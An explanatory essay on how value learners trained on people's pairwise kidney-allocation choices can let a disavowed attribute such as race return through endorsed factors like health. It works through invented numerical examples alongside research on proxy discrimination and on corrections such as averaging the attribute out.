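# What a value learner should do when endorsed factors stand in for disavowed ones

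## The problem and a worked example from kidney allocation

A value learner is a system that infers from people's choices or statements how it should decide on their behalf. Researchers turn to such systems because values are very hard to write down as rules. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared the task to recognizing cats in video, where a formal test for a cat is nearly impossible to write by hand but engineers can train a recognizer on labeled pictures. A value learner also trains on labeled examples, with labels that mark outcomes or decisions as better or worse. *Value learning*, an entry on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who described an agent that weights many possible utility functions (numerical ratings of outcomes) by their probability. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and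 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations.

However, people's choices can reflect influences they reject. Someone may think that a patient's general health should count in deciding who gets a kidney and that race should not. Health is then an endorsed factor, a feature that people say should count in the decision. Race is a disavowed attribute, one that people say should not count, though it may have influenced their choices. If health differs on average between racial groups, these two judgments conflict, even though both are sincere. A learner that relies on health will also sort patients by race to some extent, but to avoid everything correlated with race, it would have to ignore health.

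Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a similar problem. Programmers trained a classifier to find tanks hidden among trees, and it did well until they tried it on new pictures. All the training pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all those without tanks came from a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. The remedy is obvious in that case because nobody wanted brightness to count. Health is harder to handle because people offer it as a reason in its own right.

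Ordinary people already notice some of this tension. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Almost all volunteered that attributes such as race, gender and religion were irrelevant. Many accepted age as a stand-in for life expectancy. But one participant advised caution about obesity where it has socioeconomic causes, and three rejected societal factors such as a criminal record because systemic bias could then affect who gets a kidney.

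### Fitting a moral model to pairwise choices

A popular way to train a value learner is to show people two patients at a time and ask which of them should receive the one available kidney. The standard statistical tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every patient i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that a respondent picks patient i over patient j is

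P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. One hundred people judge each pair among patients a, b and c. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. Each patient then gets a score fitted to these choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be fixed at 1.00, and the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices out of 100, which is close to the data but not exact, because two adjustable numbers have to fit three observed fractions.

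Chatbot developers use the same model when they train a "reward model" on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) write the probability of a choice as an S-shaped function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. This is the formula above with the reward equal to the logarithm of the score. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

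A value learner can fit a separate score for every patient profile, or it can give each attribute a weight and compute the score from the weights. Using weights lets it score patients whom nobody has compared, which is the reason to have a learner. It also creates the problem discussed here, because the data can lead the learner to a wrong weight on health.

Critics of the method raise objections that affect how much one should read into a fitted weight. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 kidney questions. The 60 people who had to choose gave 751 votes to the more popular patient in each pair and 149 to the other. The 62 people who could also answer "flip a coin" did so 275 times, and their remaining votes split 581 to 74. The more popular patient received 83% of definite votes in the forced group and 89% in the other, so the apparent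 strength of a preference depends partly on whether people can decline to choose.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking people which patient should get an organ. They argue that this confuses means with ends, and that people should instead be asked what results they want from the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or more equity. People could then weigh equity directly, whereas in a survey that compares patients it is a by-product that respondents never see. Patient-level weights are nonetheless in use. The US allocation policy for lungs ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes, and OPTN (2022), the network that designs US organ policy, ran an exercise on the priorities for kidneys with 431 participants from the transplant community.

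### The survey by Freedman and colleagues

Freedman and colleagues studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. To find out which attributes should matter, they first asked 100 people, recruited online, to each name four that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Participants named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. The counts were 53 and 5 for health behavior, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health, meaning conditions outside the patient's control and unrelated to kidney disease. The researchers kept these three categories. The next, whether the patient has dependents, got only 18 mentions in favor. Most participants did not find race acceptable. The count for age is probably too high, since the instructions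 gave age as an example.

The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new sample of 289 people each judged every pair, making 8,092 comparisons. Respondents chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the patient with all three disadvantages in 6.4% of the comparisons that included that one. The fitted scores for a young light drinker were 1.00 without cancer and 0.236 with it, so by the Bradley-Terry formula about 81% of people would pick the patient without cancer.

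The scores served only to break ties between matchings that gave the maximum number of transplants. Even so, in simulations of five years of daily matching, pairs with the most favored kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as pairs with the least favored kind. Another simulation kept the order of the profiles but spaced the scores evenly, and the results changed very little.

A value learner does seem to need people's answers to get the weights. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models of the time the same 28 pairs and compared their choices with those of the 289 people. Many of the models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health.

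Humans show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject, and an algorithm that saw race in the patient descriptions might have learned to use it. Freedman and colleagues wrote that their filter prevents this by leaving race out, but still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias," which they left to future work.

### An example with invented numbers

A small example makes the hidden bias easier to examine. All its numbers are invented. Half of the patients belong to group 0 and half to group 1, and group membership is the disavowed attribute. The endorsed factor, x, is "no other major illness." It is true of 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The training data are past choices by people who could see which group each patient belonged to. From these choices the learner has derived a priority score:

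score = 0.3, plus 0.3 if x holds, minus 0.2 if the patient is in group 1.

There are four kinds of patient.

| Patient | Share of all patients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no other major illness | 40% | 0.6 |
| Group 0, other major illness | 10% | 0.3 |
| Group 1, no other major illness | 20% | 0.4 |
| Group 1, other major illness | 30% | 0.1 |

The average score is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 in group 0 and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.22 in group 1. The gap is 0.32, of which 0.20 comes from the direct penalty on group 1. Few people who say that group should not count would defend that part. The remaining 0.12 comes from health, since the groups differ by 40 percentage points in x and x is worth 0.3.

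### Distorted weights and unequal results

Complaints about an endorsed factor that tracks a disavowed attribute tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether the attribute has distorted the weight the learner gives the factor. The second is whether the groups still fare unequally when that weight is correct.

A weight is free of distortion here if it equals the factor's own effect, which is the difference the factor makes to people's choices when the disavowed attribute is held fixed. In the example, the weight on x, freedom from other illness, meets this condition. x raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6 within group 0 and from 0.1 to 0.4 within group 1, so its own effect is 0.3 in both. Now suppose an engineer deletes the group from the data and fits the model again. The old choices still contain the penalty on group 1, and x still carries information about the group, which researchers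 call redundant encoding. Two thirds of the patients without other illness belong to group 0, compared with a quarter of the rest. The new weight on x will therefore include some of the advantage people gave to group 0 and rise above 0.3. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

Such an error is easy to miss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers in which they varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples with the correlation reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. If the two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call controlled, randomized experiments the gold standard for collecting preferences, because the researcher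 decides which features appear together.

Freedman and colleagues' survey had this virtue. It crossed every attribute with every other, and each respondent judged all eight combinations, so a dislike of heavy drinkers could not pass itself off as a concern about cancer. Among the attributes shown, then, the question of distortion does not arise. (A respondent could still have guessed at something the profile left out, and no crossing of the visible attributes guards against that.)

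The question of unequal results arises for that survey, as it does for any other. If we delete the penalty on group 1 from the invented score and keep the weight on x at exactly 0.3, the group averages become 0.54 and 0.42. The remaining gap of 0.12 follows from people's approval of health as a factor and from the groups' different rates of illness, so it is not a mistake about what people value, and better data will not close it. A designer who insists on parity, meaning equal average scores or decisions across groups, has to change how the learner uses health and needs a moral argument for doing so.

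The harm from a distorted weight depends on how the score is used. With the group deleted, x is the only feature left in the example, and any positive weight on it ranks the patients in the same order. An inflated weight would therefore change nothing if the score is only used to break ties, as in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. The inflation matters when health competes with another factor, such as years on the waiting list, because a healthier patient may rank above someone who has waited longer. The gap in average scores grows with any increase in the weight, even if the ranking stays the same.

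### Causes and counterfactuals

Whether the 0.12 is objectionable may depend on why the groups differ in health, which is usually represented with a causal graph. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, such a graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A chain of arrows from an attribute to a decision is a causal route. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system alone. For example, a cook who forces the flame of a gas grill down to low changes how well the meat cooks but not the gas level. A counterfactual describes what would have happened under such an intervention. A patient in group 1 with another major illness has a score of 0.1. Had the patient belonged to group 0 and been just as ill, the score would have been 0.3. If belonging to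 group 0 would also have spared the patient the illness, the score would have been 0.6. The 0.6 applies only if there is an arrow from group to illness. Group and illness might instead be correlated through a common cause, such as the district where a patient's family lives, and then changing the group alone would not change the illness. The patients' records and the past choices look the same either way, so choosing the right graph requires other knowledge.

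### Four possible answers

The learner could treat x in four ways. The simplest is to keep x at its own effect and accept the gap of 0.12, because people approved of health as a reason. A stricter option is to remove from x whatever it reveals about the group, even if this loses some information about health. A third is to separate the causal routes from group to score and block only those that people find unacceptable. The last is to tell people about the correlation and ask them again, so that the learner uses their corrected moral judgments. Soares suggested something similar in 2015, arguing that a safe value learner must be able to detect what its training data leave open and ask its operators about it.

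## How an attribute left out of a model returns through other features

The obvious way to keep race out of a value learner is to leave it out of the data, as Freedman and colleagues did with their patient descriptions. Computer scientists call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness. It guarantees that two patients who differ only in race get the same score, but the learner can still use the remaining features as evidence of race, as researchers have known since at least 2008.

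### From redlining to relevant criteria

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied the if-then rules that a program can extract from data on past decisions, such as whether to grant credit. They showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. A rule against lending in one postal district mentions no ethnic group, but anyone who knows who lives there can see whom it excludes. Lenders have drawn such boundaries on purpose, a practice called redlining. In a follow-up, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), they proposed ways of combining extracted rules with outside information, such as census data, to uncover such cases.

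In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described the general problem as redundant encoding, in which a practically equivalent test replaces the explicit test for group membership. The encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. Their example was advertisers who use months or years of a person's online activity. Deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and for an interest in men or women would almost surely not hide that the user is gay, because the rest of the history would still reveal it.

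In these examples, there is little reason to consider the revealing feature for its own sake. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, discussed harder cases, in which the feature is relevant to the decision. A review in Jotwell highlights their point that analysts will sometimes find it impossible to separate legitimate criteria from forbidden ones, because the legitimate criteria also carry the information in the forbidden ones. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, added that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it is worrisome, or when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite the correlation. Using health to allocate kidneys raises both difficulties.

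### What a blind learner learns

Redundant encoding does damage when the training data are already biased. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used records of its earlier admissions to build a program for sorting applicants in the 1980s. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

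The invented kidney example has the same structure, and there the size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Past choices gave each patient the score

s = 0.3 + 0.3x − 0.2a,

where x is 1 for a patient with no other major illness and a is 1 for a patient in group 1. Now an engineer deletes a. A learner that minimizes its squared error will predict, for each value of x, the average score of all the patients with that value. Statisticians write this average as E[s|x], the expected score given x, and it breaks down by group:

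E[s|x] = Σₐ E[s|x, a] P(a|x).

The formula takes each group's score at a given level of health and weights it by that group's share of the patients at that level. Group 1's share is 1/3 among patients without other illness and 3/4 among the rest, so the blind scores are

x = 1: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.533

x = 0: 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.150.

The weight on x, which is the difference between these scores, has risen from 0.300 to 0.383. The extra 0.083 equals the penalty on group 1 multiplied by the difference in group shares, 0.2 × (3/4 − 1/3). This is omitted-variable bias. (The numbers are exact for a learner that predicts scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted directly to choices would also distort the weight, but by a somewhat different amount.)

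Because the extra weight is a product, it disappears if the past choices contain no penalty or if health reveals nothing about the group. Experiments on real data fit this. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, altered the training data in seven datasets common in fairness research. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, flipped some of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, and varied how well the other features predicted the group. They tested the models on unaltered data. Removing members of the group mattered less than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with features that reveal the group could be far more harmful.

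The blind learner gives group 0 an average score of 0.457 and group 1 an average of 0.303, a gap of 0.153. The original gap was 0.320, and removing the penalty while keeping health at its own effect gives a gap of 0.120. The penalty therefore contributed 0.200 to the original gap, and blindness removes all but 0.033, or one sixth, of that.

One sixth is also the square of the correlation between x and group membership. They match because, when the penalty is a fixed amount, the fraction of it that remains after the group attribute is deleted equals the fraction of the variation in group membership that the remaining features can predict. A single yes-or-no question about health predicts little of that variation, but a learner with hundreds of features may be able to predict the group almost perfectly, in which case nearly the whole 0.200 penalty returns.

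Even the small distortion harms some patients, including some in group 0. The score of a patient in that group with another major illness falls from 0.3 to 0.15, because most people with such an illness belong to the group that past decision-makers penalized. If each year on the waiting list adds 0.05 to the score and waiting times do not differ by group, freedom from other illness should outweigh six years of waiting, based on its own effect. In the blind learner, it outweighs more than seven and a half years.

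An engineer who still has the group labels can keep the group's influence from returning through other features by including the group when fitting the model and averaging it out afterwards. Hiding the group from respondents also prevents this, unless they take illness as a sign of the group.

### Combinations of features

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a simple proxy, a single feature that reveals group membership, from a complex proxy, a set of features that reveal it only together. In its example, a boys' school began to admit girls in a particular year. Some time later, neither having attended the school nor being above a certain age is much evidence of a person's sex. But if everyone above that age who attended the school did so before the change, the two facts together identify men. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022)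 gives a similar example, in which the language someone speaks at home is a much stronger sign of being an immigrant when the country they live in is also known.

A second feature can also shift the distortion from one weight to another. Suppose the patient records include a home address, and 90% of group 1 but only 10% of group 0 live in the north of the city, regardless of health. The people who made the past choices did not care about addresses. A blind learner given both features will still score patients from the north lower, because living there is good evidence of being in group 1. The gap between the groups' average scores rises from 0.153 to 0.253, but the weight on health falls from 0.383 to about 0.33, close to health's own effect, because most of the penalty now falls on the address weight. An auditor who looked only at the health weight would conclude that the model had improved.

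Deleting the address closes some of the gap but pushes the weight on health back up to 0.383. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that when designers remove the most intuitive proxies, such systems generally find less intuitive ones. This is awkward for a value learner because, once the suspicious features are gone, the penalty is carried by features that people endorsed.

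### Measuring what a feature reveals

Proxy capacity is how well an attribute can be recovered from one or more features. The most direct way to measure it is to train a second model to predict the attribute from those features. Ceccon and colleagues scored such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the kidney example, health alone has an AUC of 0.70. Weerts and colleagues recommend a predictor of the same type as the model in use, so that it can pick up the same relationships. A linear predictor might fail to recover race from features that a neural network could combine to predict it.

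With many features to screen, companies tend to use quicker statistics, such as correlation or mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both average over the whole population, so they miss smaller groups in which a feature reveals the attribute. Weerts and colleagues show the problem in the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information between sex and the variable "relationship" is only 0.271. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband," all but one are male, and of the 2,331 recorded as "wife," all but three are female. The overall figure is low because other categories, such as "not in family" (5,870 women and 6,713 men), are uninformative about sex.

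Correlation can fail even more badly, because it measures a steady rise or fall. If members of a group cluster in the middle of a range of incomes, for example, the association on one side cancels the association on the other. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) generated artificial data with such a pocket. The group made up 20% of the population but about 91% of the people in one tenth of the feature's range, yet the correlation between feature and group was 0.02. In another dataset, records with a value that occurred only 1% of the time had about a 92% probability of belonging to the group, and the mutual information was 0.014. A flexible model can single out such a pocket and treat the people in it differently.

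### Sharma's test for revealing regions

Sharma's remedy is a test that divides a feature's values into regions, computes the group's share of the people in each, and takes the highest share. If that share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy. A yes-or-no feature has one region for each answer, while a numerical feature such as income might be split into ten bands with equal numbers of people.

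The difficulty is in choosing T. A natural choice is 0.95, so that a feature fails if some region is at least 95% one group. But this demands very different amounts of evidence for groups of different sizes. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership in the region = Bayes factor × odds of membership overall,

where the Bayes factor is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. A share of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half of the population, the overall odds are 1 to 1 and the region must supply a factor of 19. If the group is 3% of the population, the overall odds are 3 to 97 and the factor must be about 614. For a majority of 80% it is only 4.75. A fixed threshold thus gives the least protection to small minorities.

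Sharma therefore fixes the Bayes factor B and calculates a threshold for each group from its share π of the population:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%.

The size of the regions also matters. If every region held one person, the highest share would always be 100%, and even with larger regions the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Sharma suggests comparing a cautious lower estimate of each share with the threshold. Lenders also often do not know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates pull every region's share toward the average. In one of Sharma's illustrations, a region whose true share is 95% appears to have a share of 86%, so the threshold has to be lowered.

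In the kidney example, the most revealing region is "other major illness," where group 1 makes up three quarters of the patients. Such illness affects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, so the Bayes factor is 3. Health easily passes the test at B = 19. It fails at B = 3, which Sharma describes as the conventional level for evidence worth reporting, because T is then exactly 0.75, which equals group 1's share. Sharma applied B = 3 to California census data and found that schooling was a proxy for the category "some other race alone." That group was 11.7% of the population and, on the cautious estimate, 29% of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28%.

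So whether health counts as a proxy depends on a number that the organization running the test has to choose. Sharma suggests using as reference points features that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores, which lenders and their reviewers have agreed to allow even though they clearly differ between demographic groups. This makes the test consistent across features, but the moral judgment then comes from existing practice. Sharma writes openly from a lender's perspective. He works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, including one that adjusts a failing feature so that the lender doesn't have to remove it.

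The test also checks one feature at a time, so several features could each pass and still reveal the group when combined, as Sharma acknowledges. A feature can pass even if its weight is wrong. At B = 19, health passes, but the blind learner still sets its weight 0.083 too high.

### Capacity, use and misuse

A feature with high proxy capacity may do no harm. Weerts and colleagues point out that an algorithm could probably predict skin color from the photographs in a face-recognition dataset, but this doesn't mean that every system built on those photographs uses skin color to anyone's disadvantage. That would be proxy use, in which a model relies on a feature for what it reveals about an attribute.

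Tschantz gives the example of sickle cell anemia. The gene variant that causes it is associated with race, so a model that predicts the disease from a genetic test relies on a feature that reveals something about race. It would still be odd to call the test a stand-in for race, because the variant has far more to do with the disease than race does. This would be true even if the variant were more strongly correlated with race.

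*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by two conditions. Some step in a program's computation must produce a result that is strongly associated with the protected class, and changing that result must be able to change the program's output. In the paper's example, a bank serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white ones, it meets both conditions. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, it does not use a proxy, because its choice of zip codes is unrelated to race even though its data still reveal race. A bank can also hide its use of a proxy by lending in the white zip codes and offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers then show no association with race overall, and only an inspection of the program's inner steps reveals the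 proxy.

The result and the class must each predict the other. Without this requirement, Datta and colleagues argue, the definition would flag most machine-learned models, because almost any class can be predicted from enough input data. Their scale runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect proxy, and health in the kidney example scores about 0.07. They also measured the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over firefighters' exams that reached the US Supreme Court, and its decisions for the two ranks scored between 0.05 and 0.06, so a score that looks negligible may still matter.

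The two-part definition is one of many. Tschantz surveyed how researchers and lawyers use the term "proxy discrimination" and found no single meaning. For some authors, a correlation with the attribute is enough. Datta and colleagues also require that the feature influence the output. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, also looks for unequal final results before it brings a case. Prince and Schwarcz require that the feature be useful to the decision-maker because of its link to the attribute. Tschantz broke these definitions down into seven relations, and the kidney example shows that the choice among them matters greatly. The table compares the blind learner with a score that removes the penalty and leaves health at its own effect.

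| Relation | Group deleted (weight 0.383) | Penalty removed (weight 0.300) |
|---|---|---|
| Health reveals something about the group | Yes | Yes |
| Health influences the score | Yes | Yes |
| The score does not use the group itself | Yes | Yes |
| Average scores differ between groups | Yes, by 0.153 | Yes, by 0.120 |
| The influence of health produces this difference | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving out the group raises the weight on health | Yes, by 0.083 | No |
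| Health gets weight because it reveals the group | Yes, 0.083 of it | No |

Five of the seven relations hold for both scores, including the two that Datta and colleagues use. A definition built only from those five cannot distinguish a learner that has absorbed a racial penalty from one that weights health exactly as people did.

Auditors can check for the remaining two by fitting the model with and without the attribute and comparing the weights. In the example, they would find 0.300 and 0.383. Tschantz warns that the comparison can mislead when two features carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is left out. By this check, each is a proxy for the other, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which one matters. Tschantz advises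 treating proxy discrimination as a name for a cluster of concerns. He thinks researchers who try to define it exactly and eliminate it will end up with either an artificially narrow definition or a ban on almost all classification.

Datta and colleagues' program lists candidate proxies, and a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert, decides which are wrong. When they trained a model on Japanese credit data without gender, it first checked whether the applicant was unemployed, and this was more closely associated with gender than the model's final decisions were. They noted that a lender could defend this check as a business necessity. The people whose judgments a value learner learns from have already made part of the oracle's decision by endorsing health. But they endorsed it as a reason in its own right, which supports the 0.300 but not the other 0.083.

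## The case for keeping the endorsed factor

The simplest answer is to keep using health even though it correlates with group. Suppose someone thinks that kidneys should go to the patients who will get the most years out of them, and that patients with no other major illness usually will. This view is about each patient's prospects. Such illness is three times as common in group 1 as in group 0, but learning this doesn't change our estimate of how long a given patient would live with a transplant, so the reason for counting health is as good as before. That reason would also remain if the two groups became equally healthy, which suggests that it doesn't depend on group.

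People said that health should count, and an engineer who removes it because of a correlation overrules their judgment. Such a policy would also rule out most factors, since most things people care about differ between some groups. Heavy drinking, for example, is more common among men than women, so a learner that had to avoid everything correlated with sex could not consider it.

### Training on approved features

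The simple version of this answer is to ask people which features are fair to use and train a model on only those. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried this on the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had screened for risk of reoffending. The data had nine features, including the number of prior offenses, the current charge, age and race. The researchers asked 200 US crowd workers about each feature and scored every set of features by the fraction of respondents who approved of everything in it. Then they trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible sets to predict who would reoffend.

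They compared the classifiers' mistakes about white and non-white defendants. Their measure adds the difference in false positive rates (how often a classifier wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend) to the difference in false negative rates. It is 0 if the error rates are equal and 2 at worst. The sets that most people approved of all had nearly equal error rates for the two groups, while the unpopular sets ranged from equal to very unequal. The same pattern appeared in 65,536 classifiers trained on New York police records of street stops to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon.

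Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute this pattern to their data, in which the approved features had very little mutual information with race. They warn that when approved features correlate with a sensitive one, approval may not lead to equal results. Health in the kidney example is such a feature, so their finding does not show that a value learner would produce equal results there by following people's views about reasons.

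Set size may also explain part of the pattern. Adding a feature to a set can never raise its approval score, so the most approved sets tend to be small. A classifier with no features has everyone's approval and equal error rates, because it treats all defendants alike, but it is useless. The researchers found that requiring more approval reduced accuracy somewhat. The number of prior offenses was popular and informative. The next large improvement in accuracy came from age, which the classifier could use only when the researchers allowed sets that about 55% of respondents objected to.

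The bigger problem for a value learner is that approving a feature does not determine its weight. The blind learner from the previous section uses only health, so people who endorse health would give it a perfect approval score. But it gives health a weight of 0.383, while health's own effect is 0.300.

### Explained differences between groups

The right weight depends on how much of the difference between the groups the endorsed factor accounts for. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates this with an imaginary university that admits students to two programs and whose male and female applicants are equally capable.

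| | Medicine | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Women applying | 800 | 200 |
| Women accepted | 15% | 35% |
| Men applying | 200 | 800 |
| Men accepted | 25% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of the women and 41% of the men, a gap of 22 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because most women apply to the program that is harder to get into. To measure that part, Žliobaitė and colleagues suppose that each program had accepted both sexes at the midpoint of its two rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The university would then have accepted 24% of the women and 36% of the men. The choice of program therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are what they call bad discrimination. By the same method, health explains 0.12 of the 0.32 gap in the kidney example.

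The programs' actual acceptance rates are 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university marked down. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that a model built on these rates would shift the discrimination from women to the program that women prefer. The difference between the programs would grow from 20 points to 26. The blind learner makes the same mistake when it raises the weight on health.

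Real data can look like this too. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women. But within departments, there was a small bias in favor of women, who had tended to apply to departments that were harder for everyone to get into.

If a designer ignores such explanations and forces the overall rates to be equal, the model has to favor one group among people who are otherwise alike. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) call this reverse discrimination in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. Their example is a job for which more of the male candidates are highly educated, and they consider a difference in hiring that follows from education neither undesirable nor illegal. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013) also cover the distinction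 in a book chapter, *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*.

A factor can help explain a difference between groups but account for very little of it. In the US census data that Žliobaitė and colleagues use to introduce the problem, women work 36.4 hours a week on average and earn $10,900 a year, while men work 42.4 hours and earn $30,400. The 14% difference in hours is far too small to explain the 64% difference in income.

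Two of their assumptions matter for value learners. The first is that the law or an expert must name the factors that may explain a difference, because the data cannot identify them. For example, they reject "husband" or "wife" as an explanation for a difference between the sexes because it means nearly the same thing as sex. In a value learner, the people who endorsed health have already named the factor. The second assumption is that past decision-makers discriminated only on the attribute itself. If they also marked down ill patients because illness made them think of group 1, that prejudice would be part of health's measured effect, and subtracting a penalty on the group would not remove it.

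### Averaging the attribute out

The refined answer keeps health but gives it only the weight of its own effect. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a two-step method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gave a mathematical justification for essentially the same method.

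The engineer first fits the model with the attribute included. This lets the model record the penalty on group 1 as a penalty on group 1, so that it does not end up in the weight on health. The engineer then removes the attribute by averaging over it:

h(x) = Σₐ E[s|x, a] P*(a).

Here h(x) is the new score, and P*(a) is a fixed weight for each group that is the same for every patient. The groups in the example are equally large, so each can get a weight of 1/2:

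x = 1: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5

x = 0: 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.2.

The weight on health is 0.30 again. The average score is 0.44 in group 0 and 0.32 in group 1, which leaves a gap of 0.12.

| | Past choices | Group deleted before fitting | Group averaged out after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without other illness | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Score with other illness | 0.3 or 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
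| Weight on health | 0.300 | 0.383 | 0.300 |
| Gap between groups | 0.320 | 0.153 | 0.120 |

Neither corrected model uses a patient's group to assign a score. They differ only in how they mix the two groups' past scores. The blind learner's mix depends on the patient's health. Averaging uses the same proportions for ill and healthy patients, so health no longer serves as evidence about group.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100,000 simulated health insurance customers. Only women aged 20 to 40 had childbirth costs, and 80% of smokers were women. A neural network trained without gender predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers because they were more likely to be women. A network trained with gender correctly predicted that smoking had no effect on these costs, and this remained true after averaging its predictions over gender.

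The method also doesn't require anyone to decide which features are suspicious. Lindholm and colleagues contrast a person's native language, which may do little in a pricing model except stand in for race, with diabetes, which raises medical costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. They want to keep diabetes in the model but stop it from standing in for ethnicity. Averaging works for both features because each keeps only its effect within groups. If the kidney records include the home addresses discussed earlier, the weight on address falls to zero and the weight on health stays at 0.30.

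The correction can also raise the weight of an endorsed factor. Suppose group 1 were the healthier group, with the two illness rates swapped and the penalty unchanged. Deleting the group would then lower the weight on health to 0.217, since good health would be a sign of belonging to the group people marked down. Averaging would restore it to 0.30. The method recovers people's judgment about health, whichever group benefits.

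A developer who compares models by how well they predict people's past choices will tend to reject the corrected model. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.0083 for the blind learner and 0.0100 for the averaged score. The blind learner predicts better because it reproduces some of the penalty, which also makes it a worse guide to what people value. Pope and Sydnor instead compared their averaging method with a ban on every contentious variable, such as zip codes. Using data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers, they found that averaging removes the proxy effects and predicts better than a ban.

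### Overlap and the choice of weights

Averaging requires estimating how people would score each kind of patient in each group, including rare combinations. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records education and has customers with a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the insurer has no data on what such a man would cost. It can drop the information or assume that the difference between men and women is the same whatever college they attended, but it cannot check that assumption.

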